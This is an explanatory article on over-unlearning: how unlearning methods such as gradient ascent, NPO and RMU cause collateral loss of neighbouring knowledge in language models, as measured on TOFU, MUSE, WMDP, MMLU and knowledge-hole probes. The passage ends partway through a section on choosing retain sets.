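# Over-unlearning: collateral loss of capability in machine unlearning

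## Deciding what should go and what should stay

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen data or knowledge. Developers want this when a person or publisher withdraws text that was used in training, or when a model can help with something dangerous. Retraining without the unwanted text would often work, but it is too expensive for a large language model, so most methods adjust the trained model instead. Over-unlearning is the loss, during this process, of knowledge that the developers meant to keep.

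Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, give a small example. They trained a chat model to forget Isaac Newton, and used some text about other people, Aristotle among them, to hold the rest of its knowledge in place. After five passes over the data the model declined to give Newton's birth details, as intended, and still answered correctly about Aristotle. But it now also declined to say when or where the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton was born. It had answered that correctly before, and Hinton was not in the text about other people. After ten passes its answers to all three questions trailed off into the word "Christmas", over and over. (Newton was born on Christmas Day.)

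### Why forgetting spreads

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn a text into probabilities for the next word. Gradient descent trains the model by reducing its error on a text. The error is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. The gradient shows, for each weight, how much the error would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. Each training step moves all the weights slightly against the gradient, which lowers the error.

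Unlearning usually reuses this machinery on two collections of text. The forget set is the data, or a sample of the subject, that the model should unlearn. The retain set is data that holds the model's other abilities in place during the process. Gradient ascent, the simplest method, runs training backwards on the forget set, and most versions add a retain term. The quantity to minimise is then

$$-L(F,\theta)+\lambda L(R,\theta)$$

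where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L(F,\theta)$ and $L(R,\theta)$ for the average error on the forget set and the retain set, and $\lambda$ for how much the retain set counts.

The trouble is that there is only one set of weights, and none of them belongs to Newton alone. Write $g_F$ for the gradient of the error on the forget set. A step of gradient ascent adds $\eta g_F$ to the weights, where $\eta$ is a small step size. Now take some other text B, whose error has the gradient $g_B$. For a small step, the error on B changes by about

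$$\eta\, g_F\cdot g_B$$

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and sums the results. If it is zero, B is unaffected. If it is positive, raising the error on the forget set also raises the error on B. It is probably positive for two questions about where a scientist was born, since they share a format, a grammar and much of their subject matter. The retain term counteracts this only for the sentences in the retain set, which covered Aristotle but not Hinton.

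Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, tracked this dot product through about 60 steps of gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B. The harm to other data followed the same curve as the forgetting and was similar in size. Most of the harm was in the layers nearest the input.

Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point. The error on a word is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it, and this grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. The gradient of $\log p$ is the gradient of $p$ divided by $p$. Wang and colleagues attribute the excessive unlearning to that division, because the multiplier $1/p$ grows as the word becomes less likely. In a simple classifier, the gradient of $p$ shrinks along with $p$, so the two effects cancel and each step pushes about as hard as the last, even on an example the model has already forgotten. Zhang, Lin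 and colleagues (2024) analyze that case in *Negative Preference Optimization* and call the result catastrophic collapse. In their experiments, the forgetting improved briefly and then got worse, general performance dropped to zero, and the model wrote gibberish.

Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), comes from a method that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. NPO keeps only the rejected half and treats each answer in the forget set as rejected. It minimises the average over the forget set of

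$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta}{p_0}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability the current model gives to the answer, $p_0$ the probability the original model gave it, and $\beta$ a setting. The gradient turns out to be the one from gradient ascent, multiplied for each example by

$$W=\frac{2p_\theta^{\beta}}{p_\theta^{\beta}+p_0^{\beta}}$$

At the start the two probabilities are equal and $W$ is 1. With $\beta=1$, $W$ falls to 0.18 once the answer is ten times less likely than it was, and to 0.02 once it is a hundred times less likely. Each example therefore has less effect on the updates as the model forgets it. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $W$ stays near 1 and the method becomes gradient ascent. For a logistic regression model whose forget examples are largely unrelated, Zhang and colleagues prove that the weights drift from their starting point in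 proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

That slows the collapse without removing its cause. $W$ depends only on how far an answer's probability has fallen, not on the damage elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found that it tends to favour examples whose removal harms little else, though with many exceptions, and that the net effect on other data was still negative. In practice, people add a retain term to NPO.

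### Two aims, and two verdicts on virology

Nobody would dispute that the model should have kept Hinton. Other cases depend on why somebody wanted the forgetting in the first place.

One aim of unlearning is data deletion, as when a patient withdraws a medical record or a court orders a company to remove a book. The unlearned model should then behave like the retrained model, which is trained from the start without the forget set. The other aim is hazard removal, where the model should lose a dangerous ability and keep the benign ones. No list of documents defines this target. WMDP is a multiple-choice test whose questions are a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. A lower score counts as success, and somebody has to decide what belongs in the test.

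Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the ICML machine learning conference, want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for data deletion. Part of their case is an argument about abilities, which runs roughly like this:

1. To unlearn a forget set is to produce a model that is indistinguishable, within a stated tolerance, from one trained without that set.
2. Training on documents can leave more behind than memorised sentences. It can leave an ability that carries over to new problems.
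3. Suppose the forget set contributed to such an ability, so that a model trained without it would lack the ability or have less of it.
4. Then a faithfully unlearned model must lack it to the same degree, since otherwise the ability would tell the two models apart.

Their example is a company that trains a model on another firm's mathematical reasoning traces without permission. If the model later refuses every problem in those traces but still solves new ones with the skill it learned from them, the company has not deleted the data's influence. By the same rule, the deletion should preserve any ability that a model retrained without the data has.

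The logic is sound, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the definition in the first step. Yoon and colleagues answer several objections to that definition. One is that retraining a frontier model is infeasible; they reply that researchers should then name a proxy or claim less. Another is that a retrained model may still answer "forgotten" questions because the same facts appear elsewhere in its data; they reply that the unlearned model should then answer them too. They would even accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term, provided that its qualifiers specify what counts as evidence.

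Step 3 of the argument depends on whether the forget set contributed to an ability, which the argument itself cannot establish. The answer depends on how a model trained without the forget set would perform, and that model usually does not exist. One person's records among trillions of words probably contribute almost nothing to any general skill, so the uncomfortable conclusion matters mainly for large or unusual forget sets.

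The two aims can require very different treatment of introductory virology. Suppose a publisher withdraws fifty virology papers. A model retrained without them would still learn the basics from textbooks and encyclopaedias, so a deletion that erases the basics removes too much. If the order instead covers every text about viruses in the training data, the retrained model would know almost no virology, and an unlearned model that can still explain what a viral capsid is has failed to delete the material.

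When the goal is hazard removal, the developer wants a model that cannot help anyone make a pathogen more dangerous but can still teach a first-year student. Losing the knowledge of what a capsid is therefore counts as over-unlearning, wherever the model learned it. RMU, a method that disrupts a model's internal activations on hazardous text, does lower scores in general virology. The difficulty here is deciding which knowledge counts as hazardous. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model made to unlearn bomb-making should lose only the step-by-step instructions or also the broadly relevant chemistry, a question that comparison with a retrained model cannot settle. Even once that is decided, the hazardous knowledge is hard to remove without damaging the rest because of entanglement, the sharing of structure between two bodies of knowledge inside a model.

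### A second meaning of the word

*Unlearning for Federated Online Learning to Rank* (2025), for example, uses "over-unlearning" to mean collateral loss, defining it as the inadvertent forgetting of data that should stay. But some papers use the word for an effect on the forget set itself, which could more plainly be called overshoot. In *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built on news articles and the Harry Potter books, a model has over-unlearned when its error on the deleted text is abnormally large compared with a retrained model's. This is a privacy problem because an outsider can identify the deleted records by how badly the model handles them.

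In the news half of that benchmark, the retrained model still scored 33.1 on questions about the deleted articles, measured by word overlap with the right answers. Gradient ascent and NPO without a retain term both overshot, scoring 0. They also caused collateral loss, scoring 0 on the articles that should have stayed, where the original model scored 55.2.

An unlearning method can overshoot, leaving accuracy on the forget set far below that of a model retrained without that data, and still cause very little collateral loss. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) reports a case with image classifiers in which the retrained model got 73.6% of the forget set right and a method called SalUn got only 51.1%. SalUn still had 100% accuracy on the retain set and 80.8% on new test images, compared with 83.0% on test images for the retrained model.

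Overshoot is a fault only if the retrained model is the standard. Wang and colleagues explicitly aim for "full removal", which means erasing as much of the target as possible, so 0 is the best score under their standard.

### TOFU, where the retrained model exists

All of this would be easier to judge with a retrained model for comparison. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) made one available in *TOFU*. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, then fine-tuned two existing models, Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 pairs. Because the authors were invented, the models could have learned about them only from the fine-tuning. Producing the retrained model therefore means repeating the short fine-tuning without the forgotten authors, rather than repeating the original training.

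The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 of the invented authors (1%, 5% or 10%). Four sets of questions test the model after unlearning. In order of increasing distance from the forgotten material, they cover the forgotten authors, the remaining invented authors, real authors, and general facts about the world.

Forget quality, the measure of forgetting, is based on the truth ratio. For each question, this is the average probability the model gives to five false answers divided by the probability it gives to a reworded correct answer, with all probabilities adjusted for length. For example, a model that has learned that Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction gives "Romance" a much lower probability than the correct answer, so the ratio is small. Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the model's ratios across the whole forget set with the retrained model's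 by measuring the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. A p-value above the usual threshold of 0.05 means that the test finds no significant difference between the two models.

Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores, three from each of the other three sets. The three scores, each between 0 and 1, are the probability of the right answer, word overlap with it, and a rescaled truth ratio. One very low score sharply reduces the harmonic mean. Eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.71 but a harmonic mean of 0.08.

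Maini and colleagues tried four simple methods, and none of them worked. With 2 authors to forget, the models kept their utility, but forget quality stayed below 0.001 for Phi-1.5 and never rose above 0.01 for Llama-2-7B. With 10 or 20 authors, some runs reached high forget quality but left the model unusable; one answer about an author's plans ended in "running running running". The damage was also greater on data closer to what was being forgotten. When Llama-2-7B unlearned 10 authors by gradient ascent with a retain term, word overlap fell sharply on the other invented authors, less on real ones, and hardly at all on world facts. Maini and colleagues point out that training is supposed to generalise, so it would not be surprising if unlearning invented biographies led to wrong answers about Barack Obama.

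Forget quality is a p-value, so it depends on the number of questions as well as on how much the model differs from the retrained one. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, the model before any unlearning scored 0.001 on the smallest forget set and 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ on the largest. Even a model that never learned the material can fail the test. A base model that had not seen any of the invented authors scored 0.165 against the retrained model on the smallest set but only 0.003 on the largest, presumably because the retrained model had learned from the other authors what a TOFU answer looks like.

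Later methods do much better. Zhang and colleagues found that NPO with a retain term was the only method to pass 0.05 in forget quality on 20 authors while keeping most of the utility. With retuned weights, it passed even when 90% of the authors had to be forgotten. Ji and colleagues compared many methods on Llama-2-7B. Each cell gives forget quality, then utility.

| Method | 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors |
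| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | 0.001 / 0.62 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ / 0.62 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ / 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.40 / 0.52 | 0.05 / 0.37 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ / 0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 0.27 / 0.53 | 0.11 / 0.33 | 0.009 / 0.17 |
| NPO | 0.66 / 0.52 | 0.68 / 0.19 | 0.09 / 0.26 |
| NPO with retain term | 0.58 / 0.57 | 0.46 / 0.44 | 0.29 / 0.53 |
| ULD | 0.99 / 0.62 | 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.48 / 0.62 |

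These figures come from whichever training pass had the best forget quality, which probably explains why gradient ascent reaches 0.40 here although it failed in the original paper. Nobody could choose a pass this way outside a benchmark, because measuring forget quality requires the retrained model.

ULD, Ji and colleagues' method, trains a small assistant model to remember the forget set and subtracts its output scores from those of the original model. Because the original weights never change, Yoon and colleagues class ULD as an output filter rather than unlearning. However, their own definition allows comparison with the retrained model on behaviour alone, and ULD does very well by that measure. Other tests are needed to find out whether the knowledge is still in the weights.

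Unlearning can also remove the target text almost completely without bringing the model closer to the retrained model. In a test on 10 authors with Llama-2-7B, one NPO variant from Wang and colleagues reduced a measure of how much forget-set text the model reproduces from 0.77 to 0.016. Forget quality, which measures how well the model matches the retrained one, stayed at about 10⁻³², the same as before unlearning.

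TOFU is still widely used, and Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, report better forgetting on it than earlier methods achieved. But there is no single ranking of methods. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, compared eight methods under the same conditions and ranked SimNPO, a relative of NPO, first, though they warned about the limits of their ranking procedure. Several newer papers have also dropped the original forget quality measure. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) reports "forget efficacy" instead, with 77.0 for its own method against 57.5 for NPO on 20 authors, and utility of 71.8 against 65.5. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) combines four measures into an "erasing quality". Both scores always rise with more forgetting, so a model that forgets more than the retrained one scores higher.

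## Measuring what else was lost

TOFU provides a retrained model and a fixed list of what a model should still know after unlearning. Hazard removal has neither, so the damage developers find depends on what they test. For example, RMU seems to do almost no damage when a model is given a broad test, but it can reduce the model's score on introductory virology to chance.

### How RMU works

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU together with the WMDP test, which has 3,668 four-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. A public test of truly dangerous knowledge would be dangerous, so the experts who wrote the questions asked about knowledge that leads up to the hazard, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. They also held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive. Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, scored about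 the same on those as on the public ones, both before and after RMU, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable proxy for more dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues used RMU only for biology and cybersecurity, because they doubted that unlearning the chemistry was worth the loss of general ability.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token (a word or part of a word), a layer outputs a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as its input. RMU trains an early layer to output useless activations on hazardous text and to keep its activations on all other text unchanged.

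It begins by filling a vector with random numbers between 0 and 1 and rescaling it to length 1. This vector, $u$, stays fixed throughout training. On text from the forget set, RMU minimises the average over tokens of

$$\lVert h_\theta(t)-c\,u\rVert^2$$

where $h_\theta(t)$ is the updated model's activations at token $t$ in the chosen layer, and $c$ is a scaling constant. The loss pulls the activations towards one arbitrary direction, whatever the text was about, and $c$ determines how large they become. Li and colleagues set it to 6.5 for Zephyr-7B and to 300 for two larger models, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B. Their experiments suggested that later layers have trouble processing activations that are too large. An earlier version of the method, CUT, had steered towards a direction meant to represent a novice's knowledge, but the size turned out to matter and the direction did not.

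On text from the retain set, RMU minimises the average of

$$\lVert h_\theta(t)-h_0(t)\rVert^2$$

where $h_0(t)$ is the activations of a frozen copy of the original model. The total is the forget loss plus $\alpha$ times the retain loss, with $\alpha$ at 1,200 for Zephyr-7B. RMU computes both losses at a single layer and updates weights only in that layer and the two before it, which for Zephyr-7B means layers 5, 6 and 7. Training takes a few hundred steps at most and alternates between biology and cybersecurity.

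The biology forget set consisted of the research papers that the WMDP questions were based on, and the cybersecurity forget set consisted of GitHub passages about hacking. Neither of RMU's loss terms depends on whether the model answers questions correctly. If a harmless sentence about viruses produces activations similar to those of a hazardous one, RMU will probably disrupt both, unless the retain set contains text similar enough to the harmless sentence to preserve its activations.

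Li and colleagues collected a retain set of general biology papers and another of ordinary computing text, but instead used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. RMU worked better when the retain set was very different from the forget set, since similar text helped the model relearn what it was losing. So the training protected encyclopaedic prose in general and gave no special protection to introductory virology or computer security. The unused sets might not have fully protected these subjects either, because a keyword filter had removed papers on the topics in the biosecurity questions, and the search terms for computing covered subjects such as databases and operating systems but not security.

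### What RMU cost three models

Each cell gives accuracy in percent before and after RMU. Guessing scores 25.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| All of MMLU | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
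| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

The last five rows are MMLU and four of its 57 subjects. RMU's result was good by the standards of the time, since the three older methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr-7B all removed less biology knowledge and lowered MMLU more. But Li and colleagues also say that RMU "unlearns too much", and the damage is concentrated in knowledge close to the target. College biology fell by about five points or less, while Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B dropped to chance level on virology.

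The virology score needs careful reading because many of the questions are faulty. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had experts check 100 questions from each MMLU subject. They found that 57% of the virology questions had errors and about a third had the wrong official answer. Llama 3.1 405B, a far stronger model than Zephyr-7B, scored 57 on virology as published and 93 on the questions without errors. Zephyr-7B's original 52.4 was therefore close to the highest score any model was likely to get. The errors also make the loss look smaller than it was, because they lower the score of a model that knows virology but not that of a model that guesses, which gets a quarter of the questions right either way.

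In a separate test, Li and colleagues used RMU to remove international and professional law, two other MMLU subjects, from Zephyr-7B, and checked whether the model retained the related subject of jurisprudence. Its jurisprudence score fell from 71.3 to 37.0. When they removed high-school economics instead, econometrics only fell from 45.6 to 41.2, and when they removed physics, mathematics fell from 34.6 to 29.2. The loss in related subjects evidently depends on the subject removed, so a good result in economics is weak evidence about biology.

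### Sixty-four answers out of 14,042

How can a model lose virology and still score 57.1 on MMLU? MMLU has 14,042 test questions, and EvalScope's *MMLU* page lists 166 of them under virology and 100 under computer security. For Zephyr-7B, the falls in these two subjects cost

$$166\times0.265+100\times0.20\approx 44+20=64$$

correct answers. The software that Li and colleagues used weights each subject by its number of questions, according to lm-evaluation-harness' *Groups & Benchmarks* page, so 64 answers come to 64/14,042, or 0.46 points of the overall score. That is a little under half of the one-point drop.

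Even pure guessing in both subjects would have lowered Zephyr-7B's overall MMLU score by only about 0.6 points, so the overall score cannot reveal this kind of damage, however bad it gets. The same is true of jurisprudence, which has 108 questions. The model's collapse there meant about 37 fewer correct answers, which lowered the overall score by about a quarter of a point.

Reporting subjects separately solves that problem but leaves small samples. With 166 questions, a model that guesses will usually score between about 18% and 32%. The table's scores of 25.9% and 22.3% are consistent with guessing, but Mixtral scored 34.3%, so it probably retained some knowledge of virology.

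### MUSE and the Harry Potter wiki

MUSE, the benchmark from Lee and colleagues, tests the model directly on neighbouring material and has it write out its answers. It has six criteria. Three serve the people whose data should be forgotten: the model should not reproduce the text, answer questions about it, or reveal that the text was in its training data. The other three serve the company that runs the model, which wants to keep the model useful, remove large amounts of text, and handle successive removal requests.

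In the news task, Llama-2-7B must forget one set of BBC articles and keep another. In the books task, a different 7-billion-parameter model must forget the Harry Potter novels but keep a fan wiki about them. As in TOFU, both models learned this material through fine-tuning, so retrained models exist for comparison. The scores again measure word overlap with the right answers, on questions about both the text to forget and the text to keep.

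| Method | News, deleted | News, kept | Books, deleted | Books, kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | 63.9 | 55.2 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Retrained model | 33.1 | 55.0 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent, training on retain set | 31.0 | 27.3 | 0 | 10.7 |
| NPO, training on retain set | 54.6 | 40.5 | 0 | 22.8 |
| NPO, matching original outputs on retain set | 49.0 | 45.4 | 25.0 | 44.6 |
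| Task vector | 66.2 | 55.8 | 52.4 | 64.7 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 21.2 | 28.3 | 55.7 | 63.6 |

The task vector method trains the model further on the forget set and then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. It deleted very little, so nearly all of the model's other knowledge survived. Who's Harry Potter, which adjusts the model's word probabilities as it answers, barely reduced knowledge of the Harry Potter books. The most informative row is probably NPO with matched outputs. On the books, it reduced knowledge of the deleted text to slightly below the retrained model's level, which is about right, but it scored 44.6 on the wiki, compared with the retrained model's 74.5. Some loss there is unsurprising, since the wiki and the novels are about the same characters and spells.

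The comparison is not entirely even. Lee and colleagues stopped the gradient ascent and NPO runs when the score on the kept text fell below the retrained model's, or after ten passes. Taken literally, that rule would stop every run on the books after one pass, because the original model scored below the retrained one. The methods had also forgotten very different amounts by the time they stopped.

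The privacy results show why the criteria should be considered together. Plain gradient ascent ruined the news model, but it also came closest to hiding that the deleted articles had been in the training data.

Usefulness also declined as the amount of deleted news grew from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens, and when Lee and colleagues split the larger set into four parts and removed them one after another. Losses that look tolerable after one deletion request may therefore become intolerable by the fourth. However, MUSE's usefulness score comes only from questions about the kept articles or the wiki, so it would not reflect damage to unrelated abilities.

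### Knowledge holes

All of these tests use questions that somebody fixed in advance. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, went looking for questions that an unlearned model could no longer answer. They define a "knowledge hole" as a prompt that meets four conditions:

1. It is a valid, well-formed question.
2. The original model answers it well.
3. The unlearned model answers it badly.
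4. The forget set does not contain the information needed to answer it.

One of the two kinds of probe tested "adjacent" knowledge. A language model wrote harmless questions using keywords from the forget set. If the forget set explained how to mix two chemicals into a bomb, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. For RMU, the model wrote 1,000 such questions from 200 biology papers, and 105 remained after filtering.

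To test "latent" knowledge, Ko and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a second model to write questions that the unlearned model would fail. A judge model gave the highest reward when a valid question produced gibberish, and the second model also received a bonus for varied questions. The researchers kept only the prompts with the highest reward, then removed invalid questions, near-duplicates and questions answerable from the forget set, which left 75 prompts for the model unlearned with RMU.

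A language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. These are the results for Zephyr-7B with RMU, with the share of answers that got the lowest grade in brackets:

| Test | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adjacent questions | 7.85 (0%) | 4.50 (45.7%) |
| Latent questions | 7.75 (0%) | 1.04 (98.7%) |
| MMLU | 58.5 | 57.4 |

The 98.7% means that the unlearned model failed 74 of 75 questions, but those questions were in the set because it had already failed them during the search, so the figure is not a failure rate on ordinary questions. It does show that there are dozens of reasonable questions that the original model answers well and the unlearned one answers with nonsense. For example, when asked how virology relates to molecular biology, medicine and biochemistry, the unlearned model began its reply with "In- Nomen, the ac (A) to".

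The 45.7% figure is closer to a real failure rate because the question-writer had no feedback from the unlearned model. But it comes from 105 questions built around keywords from virology and related papers, so a typical user would see far fewer failures.

Condition 4 is also a poor fit for hazard removal. The biology papers contain a lot of harmless science, and the filter removed questions about it even where a developer would want the model to answer them. Other questions can be sensitive even if those papers don't answer them. That may be true of some of RMU's latent questions, most of which were about viruses, vaccines and diagnostics.

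Other methods caused more scattered failures. Ko and colleagues used gradient ascent and NPO, each with a retain term, to make Mistral-7B forget 50 harmful exchanges about drugs, weapons and similar subjects. After NPO, the model's MMLU score was unchanged, but 31.7% of its answers to adjacent questions got the lowest grade. The search also found failures on questions about how to catch a butterfly and, after gradient ascent, how to tell whether a mushroom is edible.

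### Trying to fill the holes

An obvious remedy is to train the model on the questions it failed. Ko and colleagues tried this with LLMU but not with RMU. LLMU combines gradient ascent on the forget set, ordinary training on the retain set, and training on irrelevant replies to harmful prompts.

They first trained the unlearned model on the failed questions. Ordinary training raised the average grade on adjacent questions from 3.5 to 7.5, about where it had started. But the share of harmful answers to the original forget prompts rose from 0 to 10%, and a new search found more failures, with 65.5% of the new questions getting the lowest grade. Training the model instead to match the original model's outputs on the failed questions left fewer new failures, at 15%, but it undid most of the unlearning, with harmful answers returning 90% of the time.

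They then added the failed questions to the retain set and unlearned again from the original model. This kept harmful answers at zero, but it helped less than hoped even on the questions it was meant to protect. The average grade on 600 latent questions rose only from 1.1 to 2.2. Three rounds of searching and unlearning gave average grades of 6.1, 2.4 and 4.7 on adjacent questions, and each new search still found a set of prompts, nearly all of which the model failed.

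Some of that swing may be due to chance. When Ko and colleagues ran LLMU with three random seeds, this time updating all the weights, the average grade on adjacent questions after unlearning was 5.2, with a standard deviation of about 2. The repair results are fairly good evidence that patching individual questions does not work for LLMU, but they are weak evidence about whether any given round helped.

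### Safe questions next to hazardous ones

Holes can also depend on what else is in the prompt. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA$^2$*, asked an RMU model which pigment makes plants green, and it correctly answered chlorophyll. When they put a preface about a biosafety review before the same question, the model replied "This is a saaaa".

On a larger scale, the RMU model scored 56.4 on MMLU, but 29.4, not far above guessing, when a WMDP question came before each MMLU question. The distracting prompt might explain part of this drop, but another unlearned model with almost the same ordinary MMLU score got 43.0 with the same prompts. At least 13.6 points of the drop therefore depend on how the model was unlearned.

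This is plausible given how RMU works. The model processes each token using the activations of earlier ones, so if RMU has disrupted the activations for a hazardous passage, the disruption can probably spread to a harmless question that follows. This matters in practice because a student or safety officer may well mention pathogens before asking a harmless question.

A model that can no longer write a sentence may still rank the right letter first on a multiple-choice test, so multiple-choice scores can miss this sort of breakdown. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compared 12 unlearning methods on multiple-choice and written answers, and found signs that some of them damage written answers more than multiple-choice accuracy shows.

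### What to check, in order

1. Before unlearning, list the neighbouring subjects that must survive, and write test questions that do not come from the retain set. For data deletion, use a retrained model to set the expected scores wherever one exists.
2. Confirm that the model has forgotten the target, and compare methods at similar levels of forgetting. Otherwise a method that does nothing will look the safest.
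3. Report each neighbouring subject separately, with the original score and the number of questions. With only 100 questions, the margin of error can be about 10 points either way.
4. Ask for written answers as well as multiple-choice ones, and have people check a sample of the automatic grades.
5. Repeat the harmless questions after some hazardous-sounding text, and give the original model the same prompts to see how much of any drop comes from the wording.
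6. Search for failures, and publish how many prompts the search tried as well as how many failed.
7. After any repair or further removal, go back to step 2 with new questions and several random seeds.

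## Limiting the damage to neighbouring knowledge

The usual explanation for collateral loss is entanglement, the structure that harmful and harmless knowledge share inside a model. This is plausible, but for a long time nobody had tested it directly. A direct test requires several models that differ in entanglement, with the data and the unlearning method held fixed.

In September 2026, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt published such a test in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six small language models with 254 million weights each on English Wikipedia. Biology articles, about 3.7% of the text, were the forget set. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment counted as adjacent, and everything else was the retain set.

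Selective gradient masking reserves a small part of every layer for one subject, here biology, to separate it from the rest. When the model trains on a biology article, only the reserved weights change. On a random tenth of the other articles, the reserved part is switched off so that the rest of the model learns to work without it. The remaining articles train the whole model as usual. One of the six models had no masking, and the others had it for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. With more masking, biology texts were further from other texts in the final layer's activations on all three measures of distance.

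Wybitul and colleagues then unlearned biology from all six models using three methods: weighted gradient ascent, weight divergence regularization and RMU. Weighted gradient ascent pushes hardest on the words the model still predicts confidently. Weight divergence regularization trains on the retain set while driving the weights away from their original values. They compared the models at the point where the error on biology had risen by 0.4. Under weighted gradient ascent and RMU, the increase in retain-set error was about four times smaller in the most separated models than in the unmasked one. Under weight divergence regularization, it was about 1.3 times smaller, with overlapping error bars.

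This is good evidence that entanglement causes some of the damage, although the masking may have changed other things about the models. On the adjacent subjects, weighted gradient ascent again did about a quarter as much damage in the separated models, but the damage from RMU showed no clear ordering across models. RMU did so little damage in these models that the experiment may have been unable to detect a difference.

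Selective gradient masking has to happen during the original training. Someone who starts from a finished model has to work with knowledge that is already entangled, and can only choose what to unlearn, what to protect and which weights to change.

### Auditing the forget set

In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured how damage spreads from 100 forget sets. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subjects by similarity of meaning and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each subject. After each unlearning run, they measured perplexity on the forgotten passages, other passages about the same subject, and passages about the other nine subjects. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average error per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens.

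These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B under gradient ascent, along with accuracy on multiple-choice questions written from the same passages:

| Passages | Perplexity multiplied by | Accuracy before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forgotten | 5.20 | 61.4 → 52.1 |
| Same subject | 3.80 | 57.9 → 54.3 |
| Other subjects | 2.42 | 59.0 → 56.2 |

The order was the same for Qwen2.5-7B and for two gentler methods, NPO and UNDIAL. (UNDIAL trains a model to match its own outputs after lowering the scores of the target words.) Damage fades with distance but still reaches unrelated subjects. Accuracy on those fell by 2.9 points, almost as much as the 3.6 points lost on the same subject and nearly a third of the intended loss of 9.3. These figures are for gradient ascent without a retain term, so they show a bad case. NPO and UNDIAL did far less damage, but they also caused far less forgetting. Perplexity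 on the forgotten passages rose by only 5% to 65%.

Su and colleagues also tried to predict the damage before any unlearning. Their target was the ratio

$$\rho=\frac{\log(\text{rise in perplexity on other text})}{\log(\text{rise in perplexity on the forget set})}$$

where each rise is the factor by which perplexity grew. A value of 0 means no collateral damage, and 1 means the other text suffered as much as the target. The averages in the table correspond to roughly 0.81 for the same subject and 0.54 for the others. The predictor uses 80 measurements of the texts, such as their length, their variety and the distance between the two sets in an embedding, a numerical representation of meaning. That distance was the most informative single measurement.

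It is hard to say how well this works. Su and colleagues tested the predictor on subjects it had not trained on, and report rank correlations between predicted and actual damage of up to 0.93 for gradient ascent and at least 0.51 for NPO, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. But in a separate comparison on Llama, also on subjects held out from training, the full predictor reached only 0.54 for gradient ascent, 0.56 for NPO and 0.59 for UNDIAL. Distance alone gave 0.43, 0.35 and 0.60. The full predictor's results on Llama are difficult to reconcile with the higher figures, so it seems safer to expect a moderately useful ranking.

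The full predictor also takes a lot of computation to build, because it was trained on the results of unlearning 90 forget sets. A developer who needs to unlearn only one forget set would probably do better to measure its distance from each neighbouring subject, then focus most of the testing and protection on the closest ones. If a harmless subject is very close, it may be worth removing some passages from the forget set. Su and colleagues did not test RMU, so even this simpler approach is a guess for hazard removal.

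### Choosing what to protect

Knowledge can be close to the forgotten target in ways other than subject. In *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, Chang and Lee (2025) made Llama-3-8B forget ten famous people and compared three kinds of neighbour. If the target is J. K. Rowling, the first kind is other writers, such as Mark Twain, and the second is people connected with her, such as Emma Watson. The third is similarly worded questions about unrelated people. For example, "When was Nelson Mandela born?" differs from "When was J. K. Rowling born?" only in the name.

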